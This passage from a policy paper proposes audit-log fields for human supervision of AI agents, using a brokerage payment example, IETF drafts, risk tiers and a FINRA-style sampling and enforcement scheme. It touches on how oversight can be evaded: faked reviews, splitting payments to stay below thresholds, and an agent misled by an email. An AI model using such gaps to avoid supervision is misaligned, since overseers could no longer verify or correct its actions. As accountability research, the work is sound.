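| Actors: authorizing person | Who gave the agent its task and limits | Who allowed this? | Signed delegation |
| Actors: reviewer | A code unique to one person | Who supervised? | Sign-in service |
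| Actors: reviewer's powers | Whether the reviewer could refuse the action or stop the agent | Could the reviewer have prevented it? | Access-control system |
| Mode of supervision | Approval of this action, standing permission, live watch, later sampling, or none | Was anybody meant to look at this? | Gateway |
| Display | Fingerprint of the screen, with a stored copy | What did the reviewer know? | Review software |
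| Material opened | Documents opened, and for how long | Did the reviewer look further? | Document system |
| Decision | Approve, refuse, edit, question or escalate, with any reason | What did the reviewer do? | Reviewer |
| Times | When the agent asked, when the request appeared on screen, and when the reviewer took each step | How long did the review take? | Review software |
| Workload | Decisions in the past hour, requests waiting, agents assigned | Was there time for a review? | Review software |
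| Outcome | What happened, according to an outside record | Did the action take effect as approved? | Bank, supplier or similar |
| Links | Earlier and later events, such as phone calls and complaints | What else bears on the decision? | Gateway and reviewer |
| Integrity | Entry number, previous fingerprint, outside receipt | Has anybody changed or removed entries? | Gateway and outside witness |

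The reviewer writes very little of this record, which makes it harder to fake than a signature. But the deployer runs most of the systems in the last column, and only the firm's code, the outcome and the outside receipt come from other parties. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) therefore proposes storing evidence about agents with independent custodians.

The schema has separate fields for the person who authorized the agent and the person who reviewed its action. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) similarly distinguishes the participant responsible for a task from the person or program that signed in to do it.

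The decision and display fields mainly suit a reviewer who approves actions one at a time. If the reviewer grants a standing permission, the log should instead record who granted it and with what limits. If the reviewer watches live, it should record when they started and stopped and how they responded to alerts. If the reviewer checks a sample, it should record how they chose the sample and what they found.

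The record must also allow "none" as a value for supervision. Otherwise a deployer that lets some actions run unsupervised would have to invent a reviewer for them, and the examiner could not count the unsupervised actions. Approvals by software also need a clear label. Under *EP Architecture* (2026), a proposed framework for evidence about agents' actions, a program's decision does not count as human approval unless separate, verified evidence shows that a human gave that approval.

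### A payment to a new bank account

Suppose a customer emails a brokerage and asks it to send $48,000 to a bank account he has never used. An AI agent reads the email, checks that he has enough cash and prepares the payment. The firm requires a person to approve it, because thieves who break into email accounts often send this kind of request. FINRA's Rule 3110 also requires procedures for such transfers to include a customer confirmation, notification or follow-up that the firm can document.

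In this case the email is genuine. The table shows the log under two possible reviewers, Ortiz and Blake, who both approve the payment.

| Field | Ortiz's review | Blake's review |
|---|---|---|
| Type and target | Pay $48,000 from customer 5521 to a new account ending 0937 | Same |
| Reversibility | No, once the bank sends it | Same |
| Risk class | High, under version 3 of the rules | Same |
| Agent | Payments agent 4.2 | Same |
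| Deployer | The brokerage | Same |
| Authorizing person | Head of payments | Same |
| Reviewer | Ortiz | Blake |
| Reviewer's powers | Can refuse, hold the payment or stop the agent | Same |
| Mode | Approval of this action | Same |
| Display | Fingerprint 8d21 | Same |
| Material opened | Customer's email, 45 seconds; his contact history, 50 seconds | None |
| Decision | Asked the agent whose name was on the new account; approved | Approved |
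| Reason | "Customer confirmed by phone, using number on file" | "Reviewed, OK" |
| Agent asked | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| Request appeared on screen | 10:00:30 | 10:06:41 |
| Reviewer approved | 10:06:45 | 10:06:45 |
| Workload | 5 decisions in the past hour, 1 request waiting | 600 decisions in the past hour, 67 waiting |
| Outcome | Bank sent the payment at 10:07 | Same |
| Links | Email; bank's record; phone system's record of a call lasting 2 minutes 55 seconds | Email; bank's record |
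| Integrity | Entry 7,114, matches the outside copy | Same |

Most of the fields don't distinguish the two reviews. Both reviewers had the power to refuse, both saw the same screen, and nobody altered either log. The outcome was also the same, because the payment was sound. If the email had come from a thief, Ortiz would probably have found out on the phone, while Blake would have sent the money.

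Both approvals also came 6 minutes 45 seconds after the agent's request. Ortiz spent nearly all of that time on the review. The request to Blake waited in a queue for 6 minutes 41 seconds, and he approved it four seconds after it appeared. A log with only the request and approval times would make his review look as careful as hers.

The written reason is weak evidence, since Blake could have typed Ortiz's sentence. His workload is more informative because an examiner can count his other approvals, and 600 an hour leaves six seconds for each. But he could still have stopped to examine this payment. The phone record is the best evidence of Ortiz's review, particularly if an outside phone company also has a record of the call. It should include the number she dialled, because if she had called a number given in the email, a thief could have answered and confirmed the payment.

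A good review can also leave a log like Blake's. A supervisor who had spoken to the customer about the transfer an hour earlier might sensibly approve it in four seconds without opening anything. A link to the earlier call would explain the quick approval, but she or the software would have to add it. An examiner who sees a log like Blake's should therefore ask the supervisor for an explanation.

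### How two Internet-Drafts would record it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal to it, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone replaces it. Two of these drafts define audit records for AI agents. Both are individual submissions that the IETF has not adopted. The "Standards Track" label on their covers is only their intended status.

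In Agent Audit Trail, whose version 01 dates from 19 August 2026, Sharif lists twelve mandatory fields:

- the record's identifier, its time, and the session it belongs to
- the agent's identifier and version
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- the agent's "trust level"
- the identifier and the hash of the previous record
- whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action

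None of these is about a person. The trust level measures how well somebody has verified the agent's identity, so a high level does not show whether anyone was watching the agent.

In the brokerage example, the log would contain an "escalation" record showing that the agent had referred the payment to Ortiz or Blake. The format has no matching record for the reply. An optional field called "human_override" applies when a person intervenes in an action or overrides it, and contains a code for the person, a reason and the agent's original plan. A deployer could stretch the field to cover a plain approval, but Ortiz's record and Blake's would still differ only in the code and the reason.

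In the draft's example log, an agent approves a payment of £500 with a confidence of 0.97 and a risk score of 0.12. The log records the payment ten milliseconds later, and the whole session lasts 1.21 seconds. An examiner who searched this log for approvals could easily mistake the agent's decision for a person's.

Sharif's format is stronger on the timing of records. It requires systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act to record the decision to allow a payment before the payment happens, so a deployer cannot wait to see how the payment turns out before recording that decision. But an agent that sends customers' money to their banks probably does not count as high-risk, so this requirement might not apply to the $48,000.

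The other draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026, version 06), focuses more on people. It proposes one signed summary for each session, with about 20 required fields. These include the session's start and end, the agent's mandate, the changes the agent made to whatever it was working on, and every case that went to a human. For each case, the summary gives the type of decision, the category of reason and the number of seconds until somebody resolved it. It also counts automatic approvals and missing reasons. The people who approve actions cannot also be the auditors who receive alerts about them.

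This summary omits the reviewer's name, but an examiner could find it in the underlying event log. In an earlier version, Sato specified that each entry for a human decision should identify the person and give the reason.

The more serious problem is how the summary measures time. Sato counts the seconds from the event that triggered the review to its resolution, which would be 405 for both Ortiz and Blake. The summary also has no field for what the reviewer saw or opened. Sato's companion draft, *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), specifies in detail what a request must contain and forbids shortening it on the way to the reviewer. Those rules would help Blake make a good decision if he read the request, but they wouldn't show whether he read it. The draft leaves the difference between genuine and nominal oversight to a later document.

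It does try to detect tired reviewers. Before accepting an approval, the software calculates a "human readiness score" between 0 and 1. With the default weights, the formula is:

score = 0.25 × speed + 0.20 × variety + 0.20 × reasons + 0.20 × time on duty + 0.15 × emotional state

Each part also runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. Below 0.55, the software sends a warning. Below 0.40, it makes the reviewer rest, for 30 minutes by default, if there is another sign of fatigue, such as three approvals in a row that took less than ten seconds each.

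In Sato's example, a manager receives 47 requests in 90 minutes and speeds up from 45 seconds per approval to less than three. The score is designed to catch this by comparing reviewers' speed with their own earlier speed in the same session, but it can miss people who were careless from the start. Suppose Blake has taken four seconds over every request since he arrived. That speed is normal for him, so it gets a 1. He approves everything, so variety gets a 0. If the software accepts "Reviewed, OK" as a reason, he gets a 1 for reasons. Early in the day, with no sign of distress, his score is 0.25 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80. By the end of his session it has fallen to 0.60, which is still too high for a warning.

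In a rival draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, the agent and the outside service keep separate records linked by a shared identifier. An examiner could then compare the brokerage's record of the payment with the bank's. Their sample record of a user's approval lists the person, the time, and the agent's permissions before and after, so it would not distinguish Ortiz from Blake either. They acknowledge that their design does not work if all the parties collude. In another draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a format for recording agents' conversations, which could preserve Ortiz's question to the agent but not her phone call.

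None of this is close to becoming a standard. On 6 July 2026 the IETF declined Kühlewind's (2026) request for a meeting about auditing agents, titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The decision was not necessarily final. Later that month the IETF held a meeting about forming a working group on how agents communicate, according to its draft minutes (IETF, 2026).

### Tiers by risk and reversibility

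The most obvious objection to the schema is its cost. Storage is a small part of that cost, even if the records include copies of the reviewer's screen. At 200 kilobytes each, 10,000 copies a day come to 730 gigabytes a year, which would cost about $15 a month to store at the price used earlier.

Reviewers cost far more. If each of 10,000 daily actions got a review like Ortiz's, which took 6 minutes 15 seconds, the firm would need about 130 people working eight-hour days. If only 100 needed such a review, one or two people could do it. The firm should therefore concentrate its reviews and its most detailed records on the actions that could do the most damage.

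Other proposals take a similar approach. Zagarella (2026), in *Assurance Governor*, argues that checks should increase with risk and that the log should show why an action needed a certain level of checking. Schrock (2026), in *EP Architecture*, considers heavier evidence useful when an action can move money, change infrastructure or disclose protected data, among other cases. Moving money is too broad a test by itself, since it would treat a box of toner like the $48,000 transfer. Combining possible harm with reversibility gives three tiers:

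| Tier | Rule | Example | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little harm, and easy to undo | Drafting a letter that a person will send | Action, agent, deployer, mode, outcome, integrity |
| Medium | Serious harm or hard to undo, but not both | Paying a new shop $180 for toner | Also the authorizing person, reviewer, powers, decision, times and links |
| High | Serious harm and hard to undo | Sending $48,000 to a new bank account | All fields, with a written reason |

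A deployer saves money by putting actions in a low tier, so the self-regulatory body should write the main rules itself. It could also check a random sample of low-tier actions to see whether they belonged there. The agent should not choose the tier. Sharif's optional risk score is the agent's own assessment, and an agent misled by a thief's email would probably give the payment a low score.

The rules also need a running total for each customer and recipient, or an agent could keep $48,000 in the medium tier by splitting it into 100 payments. Changes to any details that reviewers use to verify payments, such as a customer's phone number, belong in the high tier, even if they seem easy to undo. If a thief gets the agent to change the phone number on Monday, a reviewer who calls the "number on file" on Tuesday will be talking to the thief.

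### Privacy, faked reviews and changing technology

Reviewers may reasonably dislike having software record which documents they open and how long they take. The schema covers only their work in the review system and doesn't require cameras, keystroke logging or access to personal messages. Sharif suggests identifying reviewers by a pseudonym or a role. A pseudonym is a good idea if each reviewer has their own and someone independent keeps the list matching pseudonyms to names. A role such as "payments reviewer" would bring back the problem of shared operator IDs.

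Sato's readiness score is more intrusive. The software may infer a reviewer's emotional state from uneven response times and the tone of the written reasons. It logs the overall score with every approval but must not show it directly to the reviewer. It needs consent to use physical signals such as heart rate. An examiner would learn more from the fact that Blake made 600 decisions in an hour than from this score, because other records can confirm that fact and Blake can dispute it.

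Reviewers can also fake most of these fields. If Blake opened both documents, waited six minutes and typed that he had called the customer, his log would match Ortiz's except for the phone record. To fake that too, he would have to call the right number for about the right length of time, and cheating would then save him almost no work. The phone record therefore protects the high tier fairly well, but examiners still need seeded tests for quick reviews that leave no outside trace.

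Any schema for such a new technology may also go out of date quickly. Sato's audit draft went from version 01 to version 06 between 24 May and 26 August 2026. Sharif's August version still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty, although the EU had postponed that duty in July. A self-regulatory body could avoid some of this by setting the questions in its rules and putting field names and file formats in a technical manual, as the CAT does.

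The list of modes will probably need to change first. If one person sets goals for hundreds of agents and other AI systems check their work, a human will individually approve very few actions. Most entries would then link to a standing permission or a sample, and the examiner would have to judge whether the person had set sensible limits and looked at enough of the results. The display and workload fields would still be useful, but they would apply to the reviewer's summary reports instead of individual payments.

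### Which fields to drop first

A self-regulatory body that found the schema too demanding could remove fields in roughly this order:

1. **Workload.** An examiner can calculate most of it from the times and reviewer codes in other entries. The loss is any record of how many agents the reviewer was assigned, and of other duties.
2. **Outcome.** The bank also has this information, and the links show where to look. But the examiner would have to request it case by case, and could no longer search the log for approved payments that failed.
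3. **Written reasons.** Most will be short and some will be false. Without them, though, an examiner who interviews Ortiz a year later has nothing from the time to compare with her answers.
4. **Material opened.** This removes the easiest way to distinguish a reviewer who read the customer's email from one who left the request on the screen and made coffee.
5. **Display.** The examiner could no longer tell whether a reviewer ignored a warning or never saw one. Reviewers would suffer most from this, because they could not prove that the software had left something out.

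The rest should stay, even in a very small record. An examiner needs the mode to tell whether anyone was meant to review an action. If the record omits the reviewer's code and powers, the deployer can blame somebody who could not have stopped the action. The time a request appeared on the screen takes up only a few bytes, and if the brokerage did not record it, an examiner could not tell directly that Blake spent only four seconds on the payment.

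## What a self-regulatory body could see and enforce with agent logs

Blake's four-second approval would have no consequences if nobody could demand his log or act on it. FINRA can demand stock order records and act on them because of several features of the securities business, only some of which apply to AI agents.

### How far agents resemble stock orders

Brokers can report their orders as a short list of standard events because an exchange accepts only a few kinds of instruction. An agent with access to a company's computers can do so many things, including writing its own scripts, that no list could cover them all. The draft European logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has sections on identifying which events to log and on continually reassessing that choice, so two companies could presumably both follow it and log different events. But a body that wants to check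 how people supervise agents mainly needs standard event types for what those people do, such as approving, refusing or editing a request, granting a standing permission, or stopping the agent. No such types are in general use yet, but a regulator could define them, along with types for a few common agent actions such as payments.

Many of an agent's actions already leave a record with a counterparty. If a brokerage's agent sends an order to a stock exchange, the exchange reports it to the CAT just as it would a person's order. A bank has its own record of the $48,000 payment but has no duty to send it to the brokerage's self-regulator. An agent that rewrites the firm's internal notes about a customer has no counterparty. A human review has no counterparty either, unless the reviewer contacts somebody outside the firm, as Ortiz did.

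Stock trading also passes through a limited number of exchanges, other venues and dealers that a regulator can list. The nearest equivalents for agents are the companies that supply models and cloud computing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a self-regulator for developers of the most advanced models. A charge on computing providers would fund it, and cloud hosts could offer only the versions of foreign models that it had certified. Thomas expects such rules to reach companies better than individuals. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run an agent at home. A model's supplier also sees an agent's request to make a payment but not what the reviewer did about it. Nobody could send every agent's actions in an economy through one gateway, as a single firm can with its own agents.

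Brokerage firms must join a self-regulatory body, but the company that bought the toner belongs to none, and neither do most deployers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, calls voluntary self-regulation "a floor that binds only the signatories". Congress could require others to join, but the American proposals of 2026 mostly concern developers. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on FINRA, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis's body would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In Thomas's version, membership would start at a level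 of training computation that only a handful of models reach. An office that only uses an agent would not belong to either body.

FINRA's Rule 8210 already lets it demand any agent log that a broker controls. Other bodies could get a similar right by contract, for example if a customer required its vendor to open the logs to an auditor. This works as long as both sides want to keep the contract, but a company facing a serious accusation might prefer to end it.

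The last condition is a penalty that firms want to avoid. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that expulsion from FINRA may amount to exclusion from the securities industry. But FINRA may not be able to expel a firm quickly. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion is also too severe for most cases of poor review. Suspending an agent's authority to prepare payments until the firm has enough reviewers would be more proportionate. It would be costly for a firm that relies on the agent, and it would protect customers in the meantime. A voluntary body could put the same penalty in its membership terms, but a firm could resign to avoid it.

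### A scheme that leaves the logs with the firms

Brokerage comes closest to meeting these conditions, so a scheme could start there and run as follows.

1. Each firm registers its agents, what they can do and who is responsible for them. FINRA has done something similar for outside vendors. In January 2025 it asked firms to update their information about them, and it used the answers to alert firms to vendors' cybersecurity problems, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).
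2. The firm keeps full logs that include the minimum record of supervision, and regularly lodges fingerprints and entry counts with the body. Under Emirdag's proposal, the agent's operator would also sign each record.
3. Every quarter, the firm reports a few figures on supervision.
4. The firm hands over whichever sessions the body selects.

The body would hold very little customer data, and it would avoid the shared database that the SROs found so hard to govern. The quarterly figures for high-risk payments at three brokerages might look like this, with invented numbers:

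| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments proposed by agents | 6,000 | 6,200 | 5,900 |
| Sent without a review | 0 | 0 | 310 |
| Median time from display to decision | 95 seconds | 80 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Most decisions by one reviewer in an hour | 34 | 410 | 29 |
| Refused or edited | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Planted faults caught | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Firm C has too few reviewers, and the body should ask what the firm is doing about it. But the firm reported the problem itself, and the rules should make reporting a problem safer than hiding it. Firm B has a perfect test score and no unreviewed payments, yet one of its reviewers made 410 decisions in an hour, or about one every nine seconds. The median doesn't show this because most of the firm's reviews happened at quieter times. The perfect score may only mean that the planted faults were easy to spot.

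The body therefore examines Firm B. It should also examine some firms at random, because a firm that knew the thresholds for an examination could keep its figures just below them.

### How many sessions to sample

The examiner tells Firm B to preserve its logs and asks for an index of the roughly 6,100 payments that its reviewers approved. The firm could leave the worst approvals out, so the examiner compares the index with the bank's list of payments. FINRA has no power over the bank, but it could require the firm to have the bank send the list directly to the examiner.

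The examiner is looking for hollow approvals, which are approvals by somebody who did not really review the action. If a share *p* of approvals is hollow, and the examiner draws *n* sessions at random with one approval in each, the chance of drawing at least one hollow approval follows from the same arithmetic as the planted faults:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Sessions sampled | 1% hollow | 5% hollow |
|---|---|---|
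| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 299 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A sample of 299 approvals works about as well for a firm with a million approvals as for one with 6,100, so sampling remains practical even if agents become much more active.

The formula holds only if the examiner recognizes every hollow approval, and some will look like careful work. If the examiner recognizes only a proportion *r* of them, *p* becomes *p* × *r*. If 1 percent of approvals are hollow and the examiner can recognize half of those, the chance of finding one in 299 sessions falls from 95 to 78 percent, and getting back to 95 percent would take 598 sessions. If the examiner can recognize none of them, because every reviewer has learned to wait two minutes and type a plausible reason, the examiner will find none in a sample of any size.

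Examiners can also mistake real reviews for hollow ones. If they do this with 2 percent of real reviews, a sample of 300 will produce about six false accusations. Examiners should therefore ask about an entry that looks hollow before bringing a charge.

### From the sample to a finding

The body's software picks 300 approvals, and Firm B has two days to deliver the sessions. The examiner checks them against the lodged fingerprints. Each session takes about 15 minutes to read, so all 300 take about 75 hours.

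Suppose 41 approvals look hollow because the reviewer opened nothing and decided within a few seconds. When the examiner asks about each one, the reviewers can explain 17, mostly by pointing to earlier calls that appear in the phone system's records. That leaves 24, or 8 percent of the sample. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 5 and 12 percent, or roughly 300 to 700 hollow approvals in the quarter.

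Nineteen of the 24 came from one reviewer, all on the last working day of a month. She says that two colleagues left in the spring and that her manager gave her their work. The manager had received the workload figures but did nothing. In three cases, she also wrote that the customer had confirmed by phone, but neither the firm's phone system nor the phone company has a record of a call.

The body's main finding is that the firm and the manager failed to supervise the payments properly. It separately holds the reviewer responsible for the three false notes. The body suspends the agent's authority to prepare payments to new accounts until the firm has enough reviewers, and draws a new sample six months later. The firm could appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

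The workload would be manageable. If FINRA examined a tenth of its 3,200 member firms this way each year, reading the samples would take about 24,000 hours, or the work of 13 full-time examiners. Interviews and disputes would add to the hours, but many firms would have no agents to examine.

### Who could run it

| Body | Whom it reaches | How it gets records | Its worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
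| FINRA | US brokerage firms | Rule 8210 | Expulsion |
| Voluntary industry body | Companies that join | Members' cooperation | Loss of membership |
| Certification scheme | Companies that apply | Terms of certification | Loss of the certificate |
| Insurer | Companies that buy cover | Terms of the policy | Loss of cover |

FINRA could begin sampling immediately under its existing rules, but it would see only what firms had chosen to record. According to Almazora, FINRA only suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs in its 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026. FINRA would need a new rule, approved by the SEC, to make firms keep the minimum record and lodge fingerprints.

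Among voluntary bodies, the Frontier Model Forum has the most prominent members. According to Lawfare, every major developer of frontier models except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it. But the forum only covers developers, so it cannot require a brokerage or an office that uses their models to keep a record of human reviews.

Certification covers more of how companies use agents. AIUC, the insurance company whose near-miss categories appeared earlier, has a standard called AIUC-1. Accredited outside auditors check a company's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and then decides whether to issue a certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the July 2026 version, which lists controls that a company should have and others that it may have. A company should log the system's inputs, processing steps and outputs, and should store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls.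 The standard says only that a company may log human approvals, make the log tamper-evident, and require a person to approve sensitive actions. A certified agent could therefore have a good log of its actions but no record that anybody supervised it.

The checks on logging also seem light. myctrl.tools, which reproduces an earlier version of the standard, lists a screenshot of the logging code, a configuration file or a few sample entries as typical evidence, with a check every 12 months. A screenshot can show that the software can record an event, but not that it recorded every approval last month.

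AIUC advises financial authorities to rely on records of what an agent did, including human approvals and overrides, instead of the model's account of its reasoning. Its own standard doesn't require those records, but AIUC could make them compulsory. It might lose some customers, but it would learn more about the risks it insures.

Insurers have a stronger financial reason than most certifiers to care whether supervision is real, because they pay when it fails. They could refuse a claim if the log was missing, or charge less to firms whose reviewers are good at catching planted faults, much as the nuclear industry's insurer uses INPO's grades. But an insurer has little reason to investigate a careless approval that harms somebody who never files a claim.

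### The case against self-regulation

A body that depends on its members for money may set thresholds that nearly all of them can meet. For example, it could define a hollow approval as one that took less than two seconds, a test Blake would pass. Something similar could happen in Europe, where the body writing the AI Act's technical standards draws its members largely from industry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that academics and civil society groups may take part but often lack the resources, and that the European Commission can issue its own specifications only if the process fails.

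The usual reply is that a government agency should oversee the body. Thomas would let the agency demand a rule on a subject by a deadline, write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate, and punish members directly. Most of the body's board would also come from outside the industry. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

This reply has some historical support, since it took an SEC enforcement case to get OATS built. But the Cato Institute points out that government backing tends to grow. In the early days of securities self-regulation, SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the government should keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the SROs' rules and decisions. Closer control makes a self-regulator slower and more like a government agency, which defeats much of its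 purpose. This is a bigger problem for testing new models, where methods may change every few months, than for checking whether a reviewer read an email.

Publishing statistics would be a cheaper safeguard. The Cato Institute suggests public performance measures to expose evaluators that are too lenient. A self-regulator could publish how many approvals it sampled, how many it found hollow and what it did about them. If it sampled 30,000 approvals across the industry and found none hollow, either the true rate would be below about one in 10,000 or its examiners could not recognize hollow approvals. The second explanation would be much more likely, given that 86 percent of testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

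Firms outside the scheme would have an advantage, because careful reviews are expensive. At Ortiz's pace, Firm B's 6,200 payments would take reviewers about 650 hours every quarter. A payment company that doesn't belong to FINRA could run the same agent without that cost and charge customers less. Large buyers could offset this advantage by buying only from firms in the scheme, and Thomas suggests that the US government do so when it buys AI. This should work best for buyers who would bear the losses themselves, since others, such as an office buying toner, have no particular reason to ask how the seller supervises its agents.

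Keeping records could also displace real oversight, and none of these replies deals with that. Once a firm has to report how long its reviewers take, managers will watch that number, and a reviewer may spend two minutes writing a note when she could have been calling the customer. The danger is greatest with the quarterly figures, because firms know in advance what the body will measure. The body could reduce it by using the figures only to choose which firms to examine, never as grounds for a penalty, and by changing some of the figures from year to year. In every examination, it could also ask reviewers which fields they fill in only for the examiner, and remove those that have never helped to find a bad review.
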